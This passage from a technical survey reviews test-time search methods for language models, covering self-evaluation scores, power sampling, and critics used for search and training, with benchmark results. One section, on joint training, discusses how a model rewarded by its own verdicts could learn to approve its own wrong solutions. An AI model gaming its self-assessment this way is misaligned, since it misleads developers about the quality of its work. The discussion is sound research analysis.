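The best evidence that the model's written score helps is that LATS fell from 63% to 37% without it, although it sampled just as much and was still told which answers were right. That drop is too large to be explained by the small test set, so the score did steer the attempts towards better answers. However, the model gave the score after seeing the results of its actions, which is easier than judging reasoning without such feedback.

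On the other tasks, LATS relied more on feedback from the environment. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, GPT-3.5 wrote test cases, and the share that each program passed when run served as its reward. LATS solved 83.8% of the problems, compared with 46.9% for a single chain of thought. With GPT-4, the figures were 92.7% and 80.1%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, LATS scored 75.9 on average, compared with 59.1 for the best of 30 ordinary attempts. On the Game of 24 with GPT-3.5, LATS solved 44%, RAP 40%, Tree of Thoughts 20% and a chain of thought 8%. LATS used the same operations there as in the other tasks, including feedback on finished attempts.

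### VReST, a search that only the model scores

In *VReST*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested self-assessment without such feedback. They had Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct answer questions about diagrams and charts by writing a sub-question and its answer at each step. After each step, they asked the model whether the sub-questions were useful and whether the latest answer was correct. The score was the geometric mean of the model's probabilities of "Yes", so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gave a score of 0.6.

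The program runs ten rounds of Monte Carlo tree search, with five candidates per step and at most eight steps. It then returns the path with the highest average score, or takes a vote among the highest-scoring paths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | MathVista | MathVision | CharXiv | Seconds per MathVista question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 54.6 | 14.5 | 27.3 | 7 |
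| Vote among ten chains | 62.3 | 21.7 | 30.9 | 15 |
| Highest self-score among the same ten | 57.7 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 19 |
| Step-by-step choice by self-score | 60.2 | 20.4 | 32.1 | 34 |
| VReST, best path | 64.5 | 26.6 | 33.1 | 109 |
| VReST, vote | 65.4 | 28.3 | 38.1 | 109 |

The third row tests the score directly, because the score is used to choose among the same ten solutions as the vote. This method beat a single chain of thought on every benchmark but lost to the vote on two of the three. The full search beat the vote by 2 to 5 points when it returned the best path, but it took about seven times as long, so a vote among seventy chains would be a fairer comparison. The paper's test of how accuracy grows with computation has the same weakness, because it compares one round of search with one extra vote.

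In one comparison that held the search fixed, Zhang and colleagues gave every unfinished step a score of 0.5 and scored only the last step. Accuracy fell, which suggests that the intermediate judgments contributed something beyond extra sampling.

### What reasoning models changed

These searches either predate reasoning models or didn't use them. Reasoning models check their work and backtrack as they write, which Tree of Thoughts left to an outside program. Current models solve puzzles like the Game of 24 this way, and many later models match LATS's HumanEval result in a single response. The 2023 and 2024 results are therefore evidence of how much an outside search helped models that were poor at checking their work as they wrote.

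It is harder to predict how much such a search would add now. Newer models are better judges, as GPT-5's results on PlanBench suggest, so they should guide a search better. But a model that can recognise its mistakes can also correct them while writing, which leaves fewer for the search to catch. The papers on Tree of Thoughts, LATS and VReST don't settle this, because none of them tested a model stronger than GPT-4.

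### Certainty as a score

The simplest score from token probabilities is the *average log probability* of a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

Perplexity-guided beam search scores text by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. The average is the total log-probability divided by the number of tokens, $T$, and this division offsets the total's bias towards short answers. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, measured the effect by choosing among answers to MATH500 problems sampled from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing by the average gave 67.2% correct, compared with 62.6% for the total and 63.1% with no selection.

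*Self-certainty*, which Kang, Zhao and Song proposed in 2025, takes account of every token the model could have written, not just the one it chose. It averages the distance between the model's predictions and a uniform distribution:

$$-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\log\big(V\,p(v\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split scores 0 and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.51.

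Correct answers tend to look more certain. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong answers had higher total *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are. But the paper pooled answers from three benchmarks, so the difference may partly reflect harder questions and longer answers. In the guided search that tested the step probe, choosing paragraphs by average log probability did slightly worse than choosing at random.

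### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

*Power sampling* uses token probabilities differently. Instead of picking the most certain candidate, it tries to draw a whole answer $y$ from

$$p_\alpha(y)=\frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ above 1. At the usual setting of $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This differs from low-temperature sampling, a standard technique that raises the probability of each token to the power $\alpha$ separately and so ignores what comes later.

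Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, illustrate the difference with a model that has to add 2 and 2. It starts by planning with probability 0.4 and by guessing with probability 0.6. A plan leads to the right answer 95% of the time and a guess 55% of the time. The four possible texts and their probabilities are:

- plan, then "4": 0.38
- plan, then "5": 0.02
- guess, then "4": 0.33
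- guess, then "5": 0.27

Low-temperature sampling with $\alpha = 4$ sharpens the first choice on its own and starts with a plan 16.5% of the time. The power distribution starts with a plan 55% of the time, because planning concentrates its probability on one complete text while guessing splits it between two texts. Ordinary sampling gives the right answer 71% of the time, low-temperature sampling 74%, and power sampling 86%.

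To write such a text from left to right, the sampler needs an estimate of future likelihood at every step. Ji and colleagues show that the probability of the next token $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to

$$p(a\mid s)^{\alpha}\,\zeta(s,a),\qquad \zeta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[p(\text{rest}\mid s,a)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

where the average runs over the model's own completions. In the example, $\zeta$ is 0.81 after "plan" and 0.13 after "guess". Calculating it exactly for a real model would mean summing over every possible completion.

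The factor $\zeta$ is closely related to the soft value from the theory of log-ratio scores. Talwar and colleagues show that the power distribution is the best policy for the same penalised objective if the reward is $\beta(\alpha-1)\log p(y)$. The future estimate therefore measures the value of a state, but under a reward that depends on how likely the text is, not on whether it is correct. If planning had led to "5" with probability 0.95, the same calculation would have favoured the wrong answer.

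### Markov chains and particles

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) avoids calculating $\zeta$ by revising the text during generation. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything from there to the end of the block. After correcting for how readily the model produces each version, it always accepts a rewrite that the power distribution favours and accepts others with a lower probability. It makes ten attempts before starting the next block. Early choices tend to survive only if they lead to likely text, so the comparison takes into account what follows them, up to the end of the block. This is a *Markov chain* method, in which each version of the text depends only on the one before. Its samples eventually follow the power distribution, but this may take an extremely large number of attempts.

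*Particle* methods keep many partial solutions and give each a weight. The weight rises when the latest block is more likely under the sharpened distribution than under the procedure that generated it. When a few partial solutions hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set from the old one, so that high-weight solutions get copied and low-weight ones tend to disappear. This resembles beam search with some randomness in which solutions are kept.

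The weights so far don't reflect how a partial solution might continue, so *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) adds an estimate of this. Just before it redraws the set, the program extends partial solutions with two short rollouts each and adjusts the solutions' weights according to how likely the rollouts are.

### Parity with reinforcement learning, and with a vote

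Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 for three models with seven billion parameters each. The GRPO row gives results for the same models after training on mathematics problems.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 49.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 |
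| One low-temperature sample | 69.0 | 62.8 | 36.6 |
| Most likely of 32 samples | 68.4 | 65.0 | 42.0 |
| Majority vote among 16 samples | 78.9 | 67.0 | 46.2 |
| Power sampling, Markov chain | 74.8 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Power sampling, rollouts (Ji and colleagues) | 75.8 | 70.8 | 46.4 |
| Power sampling, particles and rollouts (Nguyen and colleagues) | 78.2 | 73.6 | 46.2 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 74.0 | 49.2 |

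Without any training, the Markov chain method came within four points of GRPO on the two Qwen models. Most of its gain came from low-temperature sampling, which doesn't look ahead and needs no extra computation. This sampling supplied 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 13.0 of the 20.8 gained on Qwen2.5-7B.

Karan and Du's main comparison did not include majority voting, which Ji and colleagues added later. Majority voting beat the Markov chain method on two of the three models and slightly outperformed GRPO on one, but it did worse than power sampling on Qwen2.5-7B. The budgets differ, since voting uses 16 full samples and the Markov chain method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as one sample. Power sampling also returns a single text, so it can help where answers are hard to compare and count.

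The comparison with GRPO is less informative outside mathematics, because the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics. On HumanEval, power sampling scored 57.3% and 62.2% with the two Qwen models, against 53.7% and 56.1% for GRPO. With Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, power sampling led by 60 points. Part of that lead comes from GRPO making the model worse, since it scored 21.3% before training and 13.4% after.

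Gains are smaller once a model has been through reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues' sampler raised DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's score on MATH500 from 49.2% to 50.2%. Its scores rose by 2.5 points on HumanEval and 3.1 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The result fits the view that reinforcement learning already does much of the same sharpening, though this model is much weaker than current reasoning models.

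### Faster samplers and a test of the future estimate

The Markov chain method is slow, taking 2.5 minutes per MATH500 problem with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ji and colleagues cut that to 0.22 minutes by estimating $\zeta$ directly, with eight rollouts from each of eight candidates. Guo and colleagues kept the Markov chain but skipped blocks where the model was certain throughout, and concentrated the rewriting near uncertain tokens. Their method ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original when both used the same software. Its reported accuracies are inflated because they are the best of four settings. When Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight random seeds, the small gain over the original remained on MATH500, but the two methods scored about the same on HumanEval and GPQA.

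Nguyen and colleagues ran the same particle sampler with and without the future estimate, which makes theirs the cleanest test of whether it helps. Across three models and three benchmarks, the estimate improved six of the nine results, left one unchanged and worsened two. The average gain was 2.4 points, but nearly half of that came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, where accuracy rose from 32.3% to 42.9%. Without that case, the average gain is 1.4 points. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

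They also trained a small network to predict the rollout scores from the model's hidden states, without correctness labels. It improved eight of the nine results, again by 2.4 points on average, and the search ran faster than with rollouts. Looking ahead therefore seems to improve on plain likelihood, but the gain is much smaller than the gain from replacing ordinary sampling with low-temperature sampling on the Qwen models.

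### Training a model to match the target

Talwar and colleagues question whether any of these samplers draws from the power distribution. With $\alpha = 4$, the Markov chain method behaved much like hill climbing, accepting almost no rewrites except those that were more likely than the text they replaced. In rollout estimates, if the log probabilities of two rollouts differ by 10, their contributions to $\zeta$ differ by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, so the most likely rollout determines almost all of the estimate. In a particle sampler with 64 partial solutions, the effective number of partial solutions fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and the final set descended from only six distinct prefixes.

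To test whether the power distribution is a good target, the researchers trained models to match it. The training rewarded text that was likely under the original model and used no information about correct answers. The table compares these models with low-temperature sampling, a particle sampler without a future estimate, and two simpler methods. One picks the finished answer with the highest average log probability. The other keeps the four most likely of 16 partial solutions every 64 tokens and copies them to bring the total back to 16.

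| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B: GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini: MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Highest average log probability | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Pruning by log probability | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Particle sampler | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
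| Trained to match the power distribution | failed | failed | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

The trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the best scores on both benchmarks. The trained Phi model did worse than the particle sampler on mathematics and about as well as low-temperature sampling on GPQA. Training made the base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapse into very short answers, an extreme case of the bias towards short text. The less faithful samplers avoid this collapse because they never get close to their target, the power distribution. Matching that distribution more closely did not consistently improve results, which suggests that it is not a reliable guide to correctness.

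On mathematics, pruning by log probability came within a point of the particle sampler for all three models, so most of the sampler's gain there seems to come from keeping likely text rather than from its more elaborate weighting. Pruning is also a plain step-by-step search with an untrained score, so it can be compared with choosing among finished answers. On mathematics, pruning did better than choosing among finished answers for two models and about the same for the third. On GPQA, it did worse for all three, and worse even than a single low-temperature sample, so discarding the less likely partial solutions did more harm than good on those questions.

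## Search experiments with a value signal the model was trained to give

A score based on how likely a text is can steer a search away from the right answer, as it did on GPQA. Developers can instead train the model, or a critic alongside it, to predict how an unfinished attempt will end, and use that prediction as the score. Reinforcement learning already produces many attempts with known rewards, which can serve as the training data.

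### Why reinforcement learning produces a critic

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, gives its main reward only when a text is complete. To work out which tokens deserve the credit, it compares the return that followed each token with the return that a critic predicted at that point. The critic therefore has to score unfinished text. Training moves its prediction for each state towards the return

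$$G_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}r_{t'}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually 1 or slightly less. Each token's reward $r_{t'}$ includes a penalty for departing from the reference model, and the last token also earns the reward for the whole text. Without the penalty and the discount, and with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a perfect critic would predict exactly the value that search needs. It would also predict it for the policy that is writing, whereas the log-ratio score corresponds to a soft value of the reference model.

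Developers usually keep the policy after training and discard the critic. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, used it to guide Monte Carlo tree search. Their method, PPO-MCTS, grows a tree of possible continuations before it writes each token. One simulation has the usual four phases, adapted to single tokens and a critic:

1. **Select.** The program follows the token with the largest $Q(s,a)+c\,p(a\mid s)\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')}$ at each fork, where $s'$ is the state that token $a$ leads to. The policy's probability $p(a\mid s)$ scales the exploration bonus, so the search tries likely tokens first.
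2. **Expand.** It adds the policy's $k$ most likely next tokens as branches.
3. **Evaluate.** The critic scores the new state, which replaces a rollout.
4. **Back up.** Each $Q(s,a)$ along the path becomes the token's own reward plus the discounted average value found beyond it.

After 10 to 50 simulations, the program chooses a token according to how often the search visited it, and starts again from there.

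Standard tree search gives an untried branch a $Q$ of 0, which works badly here because a PPO critic's values can be in the tens. Suppose the current text has a value of 10, $c$ is 8, and the policy gives token A a probability of 0.5 and token B a probability of 0.3. The search tries A first and finds a value of 10. If B's $Q$ starts at 0, the search visits A 20 times before trying B. Liu and colleagues instead set each new branch's initial $Q$ to the critic's value for its parent state, here 10, so the search tries B right after its first visit to A. Without this change, the best success rate they found on one task was 7 points lower, and at the usual setting of $c$, the share of distinct word pairs in the output fell from 0.79 to 0.36.

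### Large gains in sentiment and toxicity

In the main task, GPT-2 large had to continue a negative prompt in a positive tone, or the reverse, in at most 20 tokens. Search with 50 simulations per token raised the share of continuations with the desired sentiment from 52.4% to 86.7% for positive text and from 65.3% to 91.1% for negative text. In a second task, search lowered the toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations by 34% on average. Human raters also found more of the desired sentiment in text produced with search, but they more often judged text produced without it more relevant to the prompt.

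Gains were smaller on tasks that depend less on style. When a model wrote facts to help another model answer common-sense questions, the search raised the second model's accuracy from 58.7% to 59.1%. The search also raised a seven-billion-parameter chatbot's win rate with human raters by 5 points.

The comparisons on positive sentiment help separate the critic's contribution from the search's. The reward model in the table is the sentiment classifier that supplied the reward in training. A different language model computes perplexity, and lower values indicate more fluent text.

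| Method | Positive continuations (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52.4 | 3.57 |
| Best of 50, chosen by the critic | 51.5 | 3.56 |
| Best of 50, chosen by the reward model | 72.2 | 3.58 |
| Each token chosen with the critic, no tree | 62.5 | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0 | 3.80 |
| Tree search with the critic | 86.7 | 3.42 |
| Policy trained for 500 steps instead of 100 | 75.5 | 3.87 |
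| The same policy plus tree search with its critic | 96.2 | 3.72 |

Tree search with the reward model gained 28.6 points over the policy alone, and using the critic added another 5.7. Most of the gain therefore came from searching with any reasonable score. The reward model's task was easy because a few words often reveal the tone of a text. It is much harder to predict how a mathematical solution will end from half of it, so these experiments are weak evidence about reasoning.

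The critic did not help in choosing among finished texts, probably because PPO trains it on the states before each token but not on the completed text. Using it to choose one token at a time also worked poorly, and in the chatbot task this cut the average reward from 1.72 to 0.89. That fits the result from Gao and colleagues, whose log-ratio score changed almost at random when the policy added a single token. Tree search can reduce such noise by looking several tokens ahead and averaging many critic scores. But with fifty simulations per token, it takes roughly 100 times as much computation as ordinary generation if no parts of the tree are reused.

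### A value layer inside the policy

A PPO critic is often a second network as large as the policy. In *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead built the value estimate into the policy. They added a single layer that reads the hidden state at the end of each step and outputs a number between −1 (certain failure) and 1 (certain success). The layer resembles a linear probe, but training also changes the rest of the network, so the hidden states can adapt to predicting value.

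The researchers started from DeepSeekMath-Base-7B and 15,000 mathematics problems with final answers but no worked solutions. In each of three training rounds, the model wrote solutions through tree search, mixing text with executed Python code. A finished solution scored 1 if its answer was right and −1 if it was wrong, while the value layer scored unfinished solutions. The training target for a step was the average score of the simulations that passed through it. If two simulations ended in right answers, one ended in a wrong answer and one stopped at a state that the value layer scored at 0.2, the target would be (1 + 1 − 1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.3.

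The model then learned to write and to evaluate by minimising one combined loss:

$$-\log\pi(x^{+}\mid q)+w\sum_{s}\big(V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big)^2$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $x^{+}$ is a correct solution and $\tilde V(s)$ is the target from the tree. The sum runs over the steps of correct and incorrect solutions, and $w$ sets the weight of the value part. The model therefore imitates only correct solutions but learns values from both kinds.

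The table shows results on the 5,000 test problems in MATH. The beam searches sample five continuations from each partial solution they hold.

| Method | Problems solved (%) | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 53.6 | 1.6 |
| Majority vote among five solutions | 61.8 | 2.9 |
| Beam search, keeping one partial solution | 62.8 | 3.1 |
| Beam search, keeping three | 66.3 | 2.3 |
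| Beam search, keeping five | 66.0 | 4.7 |
| Tree search with 40 simulations | 64.0 | 10.1 |

The value layer steered the search. Choosing among the five continuations at random would seldom beat greedy decoding, so most of the nine-point gain from the narrowest beam must come from the scores. The search's lead over a majority vote among five solutions is less impressive. It is one point when the search keeps one partial solution, which takes a similar amount of sampling, and 4.5 points when it keeps three. But the wider search samples up to 15 continuations per step, so a vote among 15 solutions would be a fairer comparison. The wider search did take less time than the vote among five, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the search's shorter solutions.

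The same pattern appeared on problems from other sources. On 385 questions from Chinese university entrance exams, greedy decoding solved 40.5% and the three-solution beam search solved 51.4%. When the researchers started from Llama 3, a general-purpose model that is weaker at mathematics, the search raised the MATH score by only 5.1 points.

Some of the value layer's accuracy may come from the Python interpreter. The layer reads each step after the code has run, so an error message or an absurd output can reveal a bad step. Models that reason only in prose don't get this feedback.

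On the training problems, the values along wrong solutions tended towards −1. On the test problems, they formed two clusters, one near −1 and the other near 1. The layer therefore gave low values to many wrong solutions but high values to others, and a search guided by it will keep those others to the end.

### One model to solve and to judge

Many newer training methods save memory by dropping the critic, and with it the value signal. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, replaced it with a trained version of P(True). During reinforcement learning, the model writes solutions and a program checks their answers. Their method, RL<sup>V</sup>, uses the same solutions to train the same model to answer "Is this solution correct?" with "Yes" or "No". The combined objective is

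$$J=J_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(c\mid x,y)\right]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the solution, $c$ is the correct verdict and $\lambda$ sets the weight of judging relative to solving. Each batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so always answering "Yes" doesn't pay.

At test time, the model writes many solutions, and the program adds up the probabilities of "Yes" for all solutions with the same final answer. Suppose three solutions to the sum problem end in 3267, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and two end in 3367, with 0.9 and 0.8. The answer 3267 would win a plain vote, but 3367 wins the weighted vote by 1.7 to 0.4.

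With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 512 solutions per problem, RL<sup>V</sup> scored 4% higher on MATH500 than a baseline trained with the same reinforcement learning but not trained as a judge. Both models used a weighted vote, and the baseline's weights were P(True) scores it had not been trained to give. RL<sup>V</sup> reached the same accuracy with up to 32 times less computation. Its lead exceeded 10% on graduate-level physics questions, although both models had trained only on mathematics. The gains persisted in a seven-billion-parameter model.

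As Sareen and colleagues increased the weight $\lambda$, the accuracy of the model's verdicts on a balanced set of right and wrong solutions rose from about 50%, which is guessing, to about 80%. With one training method, accuracy on single attempts at solving problems fell from about 54% to 35%. With another, it was highest at $\lambda=1$, where the verdicts were also accurate. Joint training can therefore help or harm the policy, depending on the algorithm and the weight.

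Sareen and colleagues also tried adding a separate output layer to score solutions, much as AlphaMath does. It judged solutions less well than the yes-or-no question did, and the model also solved fewer problems. This doesn't show that a value layer is a bad choice in general, because the two papers differ in too many ways. For example, AlphaMath trained its layer on steps from a search tree, while Sareen and colleagues trained and tested theirs on finished solutions.

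A PPO critic trained on the same base model could also rank solutions, but less well than RL<sup>V</sup>. Averaging the critic's values over all the tokens worked better than using the last token's value, perhaps for the same reason that Liu and colleagues' critic failed to choose among finished texts. PPO didn't train the critic to rank complete solutions. RL<sup>V</sup> did learn to judge them, but the experiments used it only for that, so they don't show whether its probability of "Yes" would rank partial solutions. A developer could train it to do so with prefixes labeled by how their attempts ended, as Gao and colleagues did with the log-ratio.

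### Improving a value model without rewards

AlphaMath and RL<sup>V</sup> both need problems with known answers. For tasks such as shopping on a website, checking success can require people or costly access to the environment. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (Mendes and Ritter, 2025) presents *self-taught lookahead*, a method for training a value model without such checks. It relies on the fact that it is often easier to judge a state after seeing what can follow it.

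The value model first rates the states that each proposed action leads to. The new target for the original state $s$ is then

$$y(s)=\gamma\max_{a}V(s_a)$$

where $s_a$ is the state after action $a$. Suppose a page of search results has a rating of 0.4, and opening its three products leads to pages rated 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5. With $\gamma=1$, the target for the results page becomes 0.9. This is the update from *value iteration*, a classical planning method, but without the reward term.

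The model trains on a short text that names the best action, describes the resulting page, explains that page's rating and then gives the numerical target. When it sees a new page, it writes a predicted step of this kind before scoring the page. In an ablation, training on the numbers alone raised success from 30% to 34%, while adding the descriptions and explanations raised it to 42%. These rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a test of only 50 tasks, so the difference between 34% and 42% may be four tasks.

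The main experiment used WebShop, where an agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. GPT-3.5-turbo proposed the actions, and the agent took the one the value model rated highest. The value model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on about 1,500 examples from 50 tasks. The table gives success rates on 500 other tasks. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

| Value model | With GPT-3.5-turbo as policy (%) | With GPT-4o as policy (%) |
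|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 26.4 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, self-taught | 36.6 | 40.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.6 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6 | 40.8 |

The trained model closed about 70% of the gap to GPT-4o with the weaker policy and nearly all of it with the stronger one. A reasoning model of the same size, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the untrained Llama. Searching with the trained model cost about a tenth as much as searching with GPT-4o as the judge. The later conference version of *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* reports a relative improvement of over 39% and extends the method to questions that require several facts.

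These experiments show that a language model can improve its own value estimates without correctness labels. The policy and the value model are different networks, though, so the experiments don't show a policy steering itself. A developer could apply the same training to the policy's weights, but would need to test separately how it affects the policy's ability to act.

### Restarting where a better ending seems likely

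Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTS-TTPO*, tested a learned critic on newer models and compared its guidance with perfect knowledge of the results. Their search begins with complete solutions and decides where to rewrite them. At each position it estimates how much the policy would gain, on average, by writing a new ending:

$$\Delta(s_t)=V(s_t)-G_t$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate at that position and $G_t$ is the return from the ending already written. If a solution has a value of 0.8 after its third step but then goes wrong, the expected gain from restarting there is 0.8. In a real search the result is unknown, so the critic's last estimate before the end stands in for it.

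Lu and colleagues prove that, given exact values and a few other conditions, an additional restart never lowers the expected return. They confirmed this on 32 small artificial problems, where every increase in the search budget improved the result. They also tested a learned critic on 902 mathematics problems, with a policy based on Qwen3-1.7B. After fifteen rounds of search, accuracy on the path the critic selected had risen by 2.5 points, about a fifth of the 11.9-point gain when the search had access to which answers were right.

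A second test compared critic-guided search with a plain majority vote, giving both the same number of rollouts. The search also ended with a vote among the solutions the critic preferred.

| Rollouts per problem | Plain vote (%) | Critic-guided search and vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| 128 | 66.9 | 67.9 |

The critic added about one point, or nine of 902 problems, at either budget. Plain voting gained little more than that from 16 times as many rollouts, so one point is useful here, but it is much less than the improvements over single attempts that search papers often emphasise. The comparison puts the guided search at a disadvantage by counting a shorter, rewritten ending as a full rollout, but it leaves out the compute used to run the critic.

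The search helped more during training, when it could use correct answers. Across four Qwen3 models, policies trained on the search trees averaged 0.7 to 2.3 points higher on single attempts than policies trained with PPO.

### When the policy changes

A value estimate can become outdated when the policy changes. State B in the sum problem, which adds the numbers one by one, might have a value of 0.25 for a policy that often makes mistakes in long calculations. If further training makes the policy reliable at addition, the state's value could rise to 0.9, but a critic that hasn't been updated would still give it a low score, and the search would discard it.

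PPO limits this problem by updating the critic and the policy together, and AlphaMath retrains its value layer in every round. The risk returns when a developer fine-tunes the policy again without the critic, or gives the policy new tools. Search also causes a milder mismatch. The critic predicts what happens if the policy continues by ordinary sampling, but the search will keep choosing among several steps. A state with a few excellent continuations may therefore deserve a higher score than the critic gives it.

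Sareen and colleagues found that their trained RL<sup>V</sup> judge was somewhat robust to a change of policy. They used it on solutions from the original base model, which solved 34.1% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 58.6% for the trained model. The weighted vote still beat a plain vote by 5%. However, the test covered only finished solutions, whose correctness doesn't depend on which model wrote them. The value of a partial solution depends on the model that will complete it, so a judge that transfers well between policies on finished solutions could still be a poor guide to unfinished ones.

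### Errors that training can reinforce

In *bootstrapping*, a model learns its value estimates partly from its own earlier estimates, so a mistake can spread from one state to another. AlphaMath limits this by checking final answers. If the value layer overrates a bad step, the search explores it and finds wrong answers, which lower the step's next training target. Underrating a good step is harder to correct, because the search may rarely visit it and so never find evidence that the score was too low. AlphaMath's ten trees per problem and its exploration bonus reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

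Judging solutions only by their final answer can also reward bad steps. Chen and colleagues found solutions in which every piece of code crashed but the model still gave the right answer. They removed these solutions before training, because the value layer would otherwise have learned to rate such steps highly. They stopped training after three rounds. By then, accuracy on the easier test problems had begun to fall, although the model was still solving more of its training problems.

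Self-taught lookahead has less protection because no reward enters its update. Taking the maximum also creates an upward bias. If five successor states are each worth 0.5 and their ratings have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest rating will average about 0.62. Repeating the update can compound that error. The bias can also change how states rank, because it is larger for states with more successors or less reliable ratings. A discount factor below 1 offsets some of the inflation but doesn't remove these differences.

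Mendes and Ritter's results are consistent with a process that needs some reliable ratings to build on. On WebShop, a second round of training brought no further improvement, which they attribute to the difficulty of predicting more than one step ahead. On the Game of 24, success on puzzles the model had not trained on fell at first and recovered only in later rounds. They suggest that the early models had seen too few examples and had not yet learned from ratings of finished puzzles, which are easier to judge. Repeated updates can use those better ratings to improve the ratings of earlier states. On tasks where the model also misjudges finished work, the same updates would spread its errors to earlier states.

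### Can joint training teach a model to flatter itself?

If one set of weights both writes and grades solutions, training might teach it to approve whatever it writes, depending on what is rewarded. In RL<sup>V</sup>, the policy's reward comes from an answer check, and the judge is trained on the same check. A false "Yes" raises the judging loss and adds nothing to the policy's reward, so the objective gives the model no incentive to approve its own wrong solutions. That incentive would appear if a developer rewarded the policy for its own verdicts, because the model could then raise its score by judging more leniently as well as by solving problems better.

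The measured results fit this reasoning. The joint model judged solutions about as accurately as a separate verifier trained on data from the same run, and its judgments remained useful on the base model's solutions. The joint model could still overlook its own particular mistakes. Matching the separate verifier's accuracy is only limited evidence against this, because a verifier trained on the same data could miss the same mistakes. A more direct test would compare the joint model's scores for its own wrong answers with its scores for equally wrong answers from another model, as Kim and Kang did with models that had no such training.

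## What search does to an inaccurate score

Scores that are right on average can still lead a search to pick bad candidates. The search keeps the highest-scoring candidates, and a candidate can score high because it is good or because the scorer overrated it. The more candidates the search compares, the larger the biggest overestimate is likely to be. A wider search is therefore more affected by the scorer's rare large errors, and it can end with worse answers than a narrow one.

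### The winner's curse

Economists call this effect the *winner's curse*, after auctions won by the bidder who most overestimates the item's worth. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives its size for $N$ equally good candidates whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score overstates its candidate's quality by $\sigma m_N$ on average, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 4 candidates $m_N$ is 1.03, and for 16 it is 1.77.

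When the candidates differ in quality, the overstatement shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,m_N$, where $\lambda$ is the score's *reliability*, the share of its variance that reflects real differences in quality. Reliability is likely to be low in step-by-step search, because candidate steps from the same state often have similar values.

An inflated score does no harm by itself. If scoring errors follow the same distribution for good and bad candidates, a higher-scoring candidate is still more likely to be good. Suppose half of all candidate steps are right, and right steps score one standard deviation higher on average. Picking the higher-scoring of two steps then raises the chance of a right step from 50% to 63%. Errors do damage when they favour bad steps, and when their effects accumulate over many rounds. If each round has a 5% chance of discarding every state that could still succeed,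 only 36% of searches keep such a state through twenty rounds.

A model can be accurate on average and still make errors that favour bad choices. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a prediction model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and learns from unlimited randomised data. The option with the best predicted outcome is worth nothing, yet the model predicts more than half of the maximum for it. The model is badly wrong only about a small set of options, but optimisation picks from that set. A search can likewise pick the steps that a value estimate gets badly wrong, even if the estimate performs well on the policy's ordinary text.

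### A limit on the number of candidates

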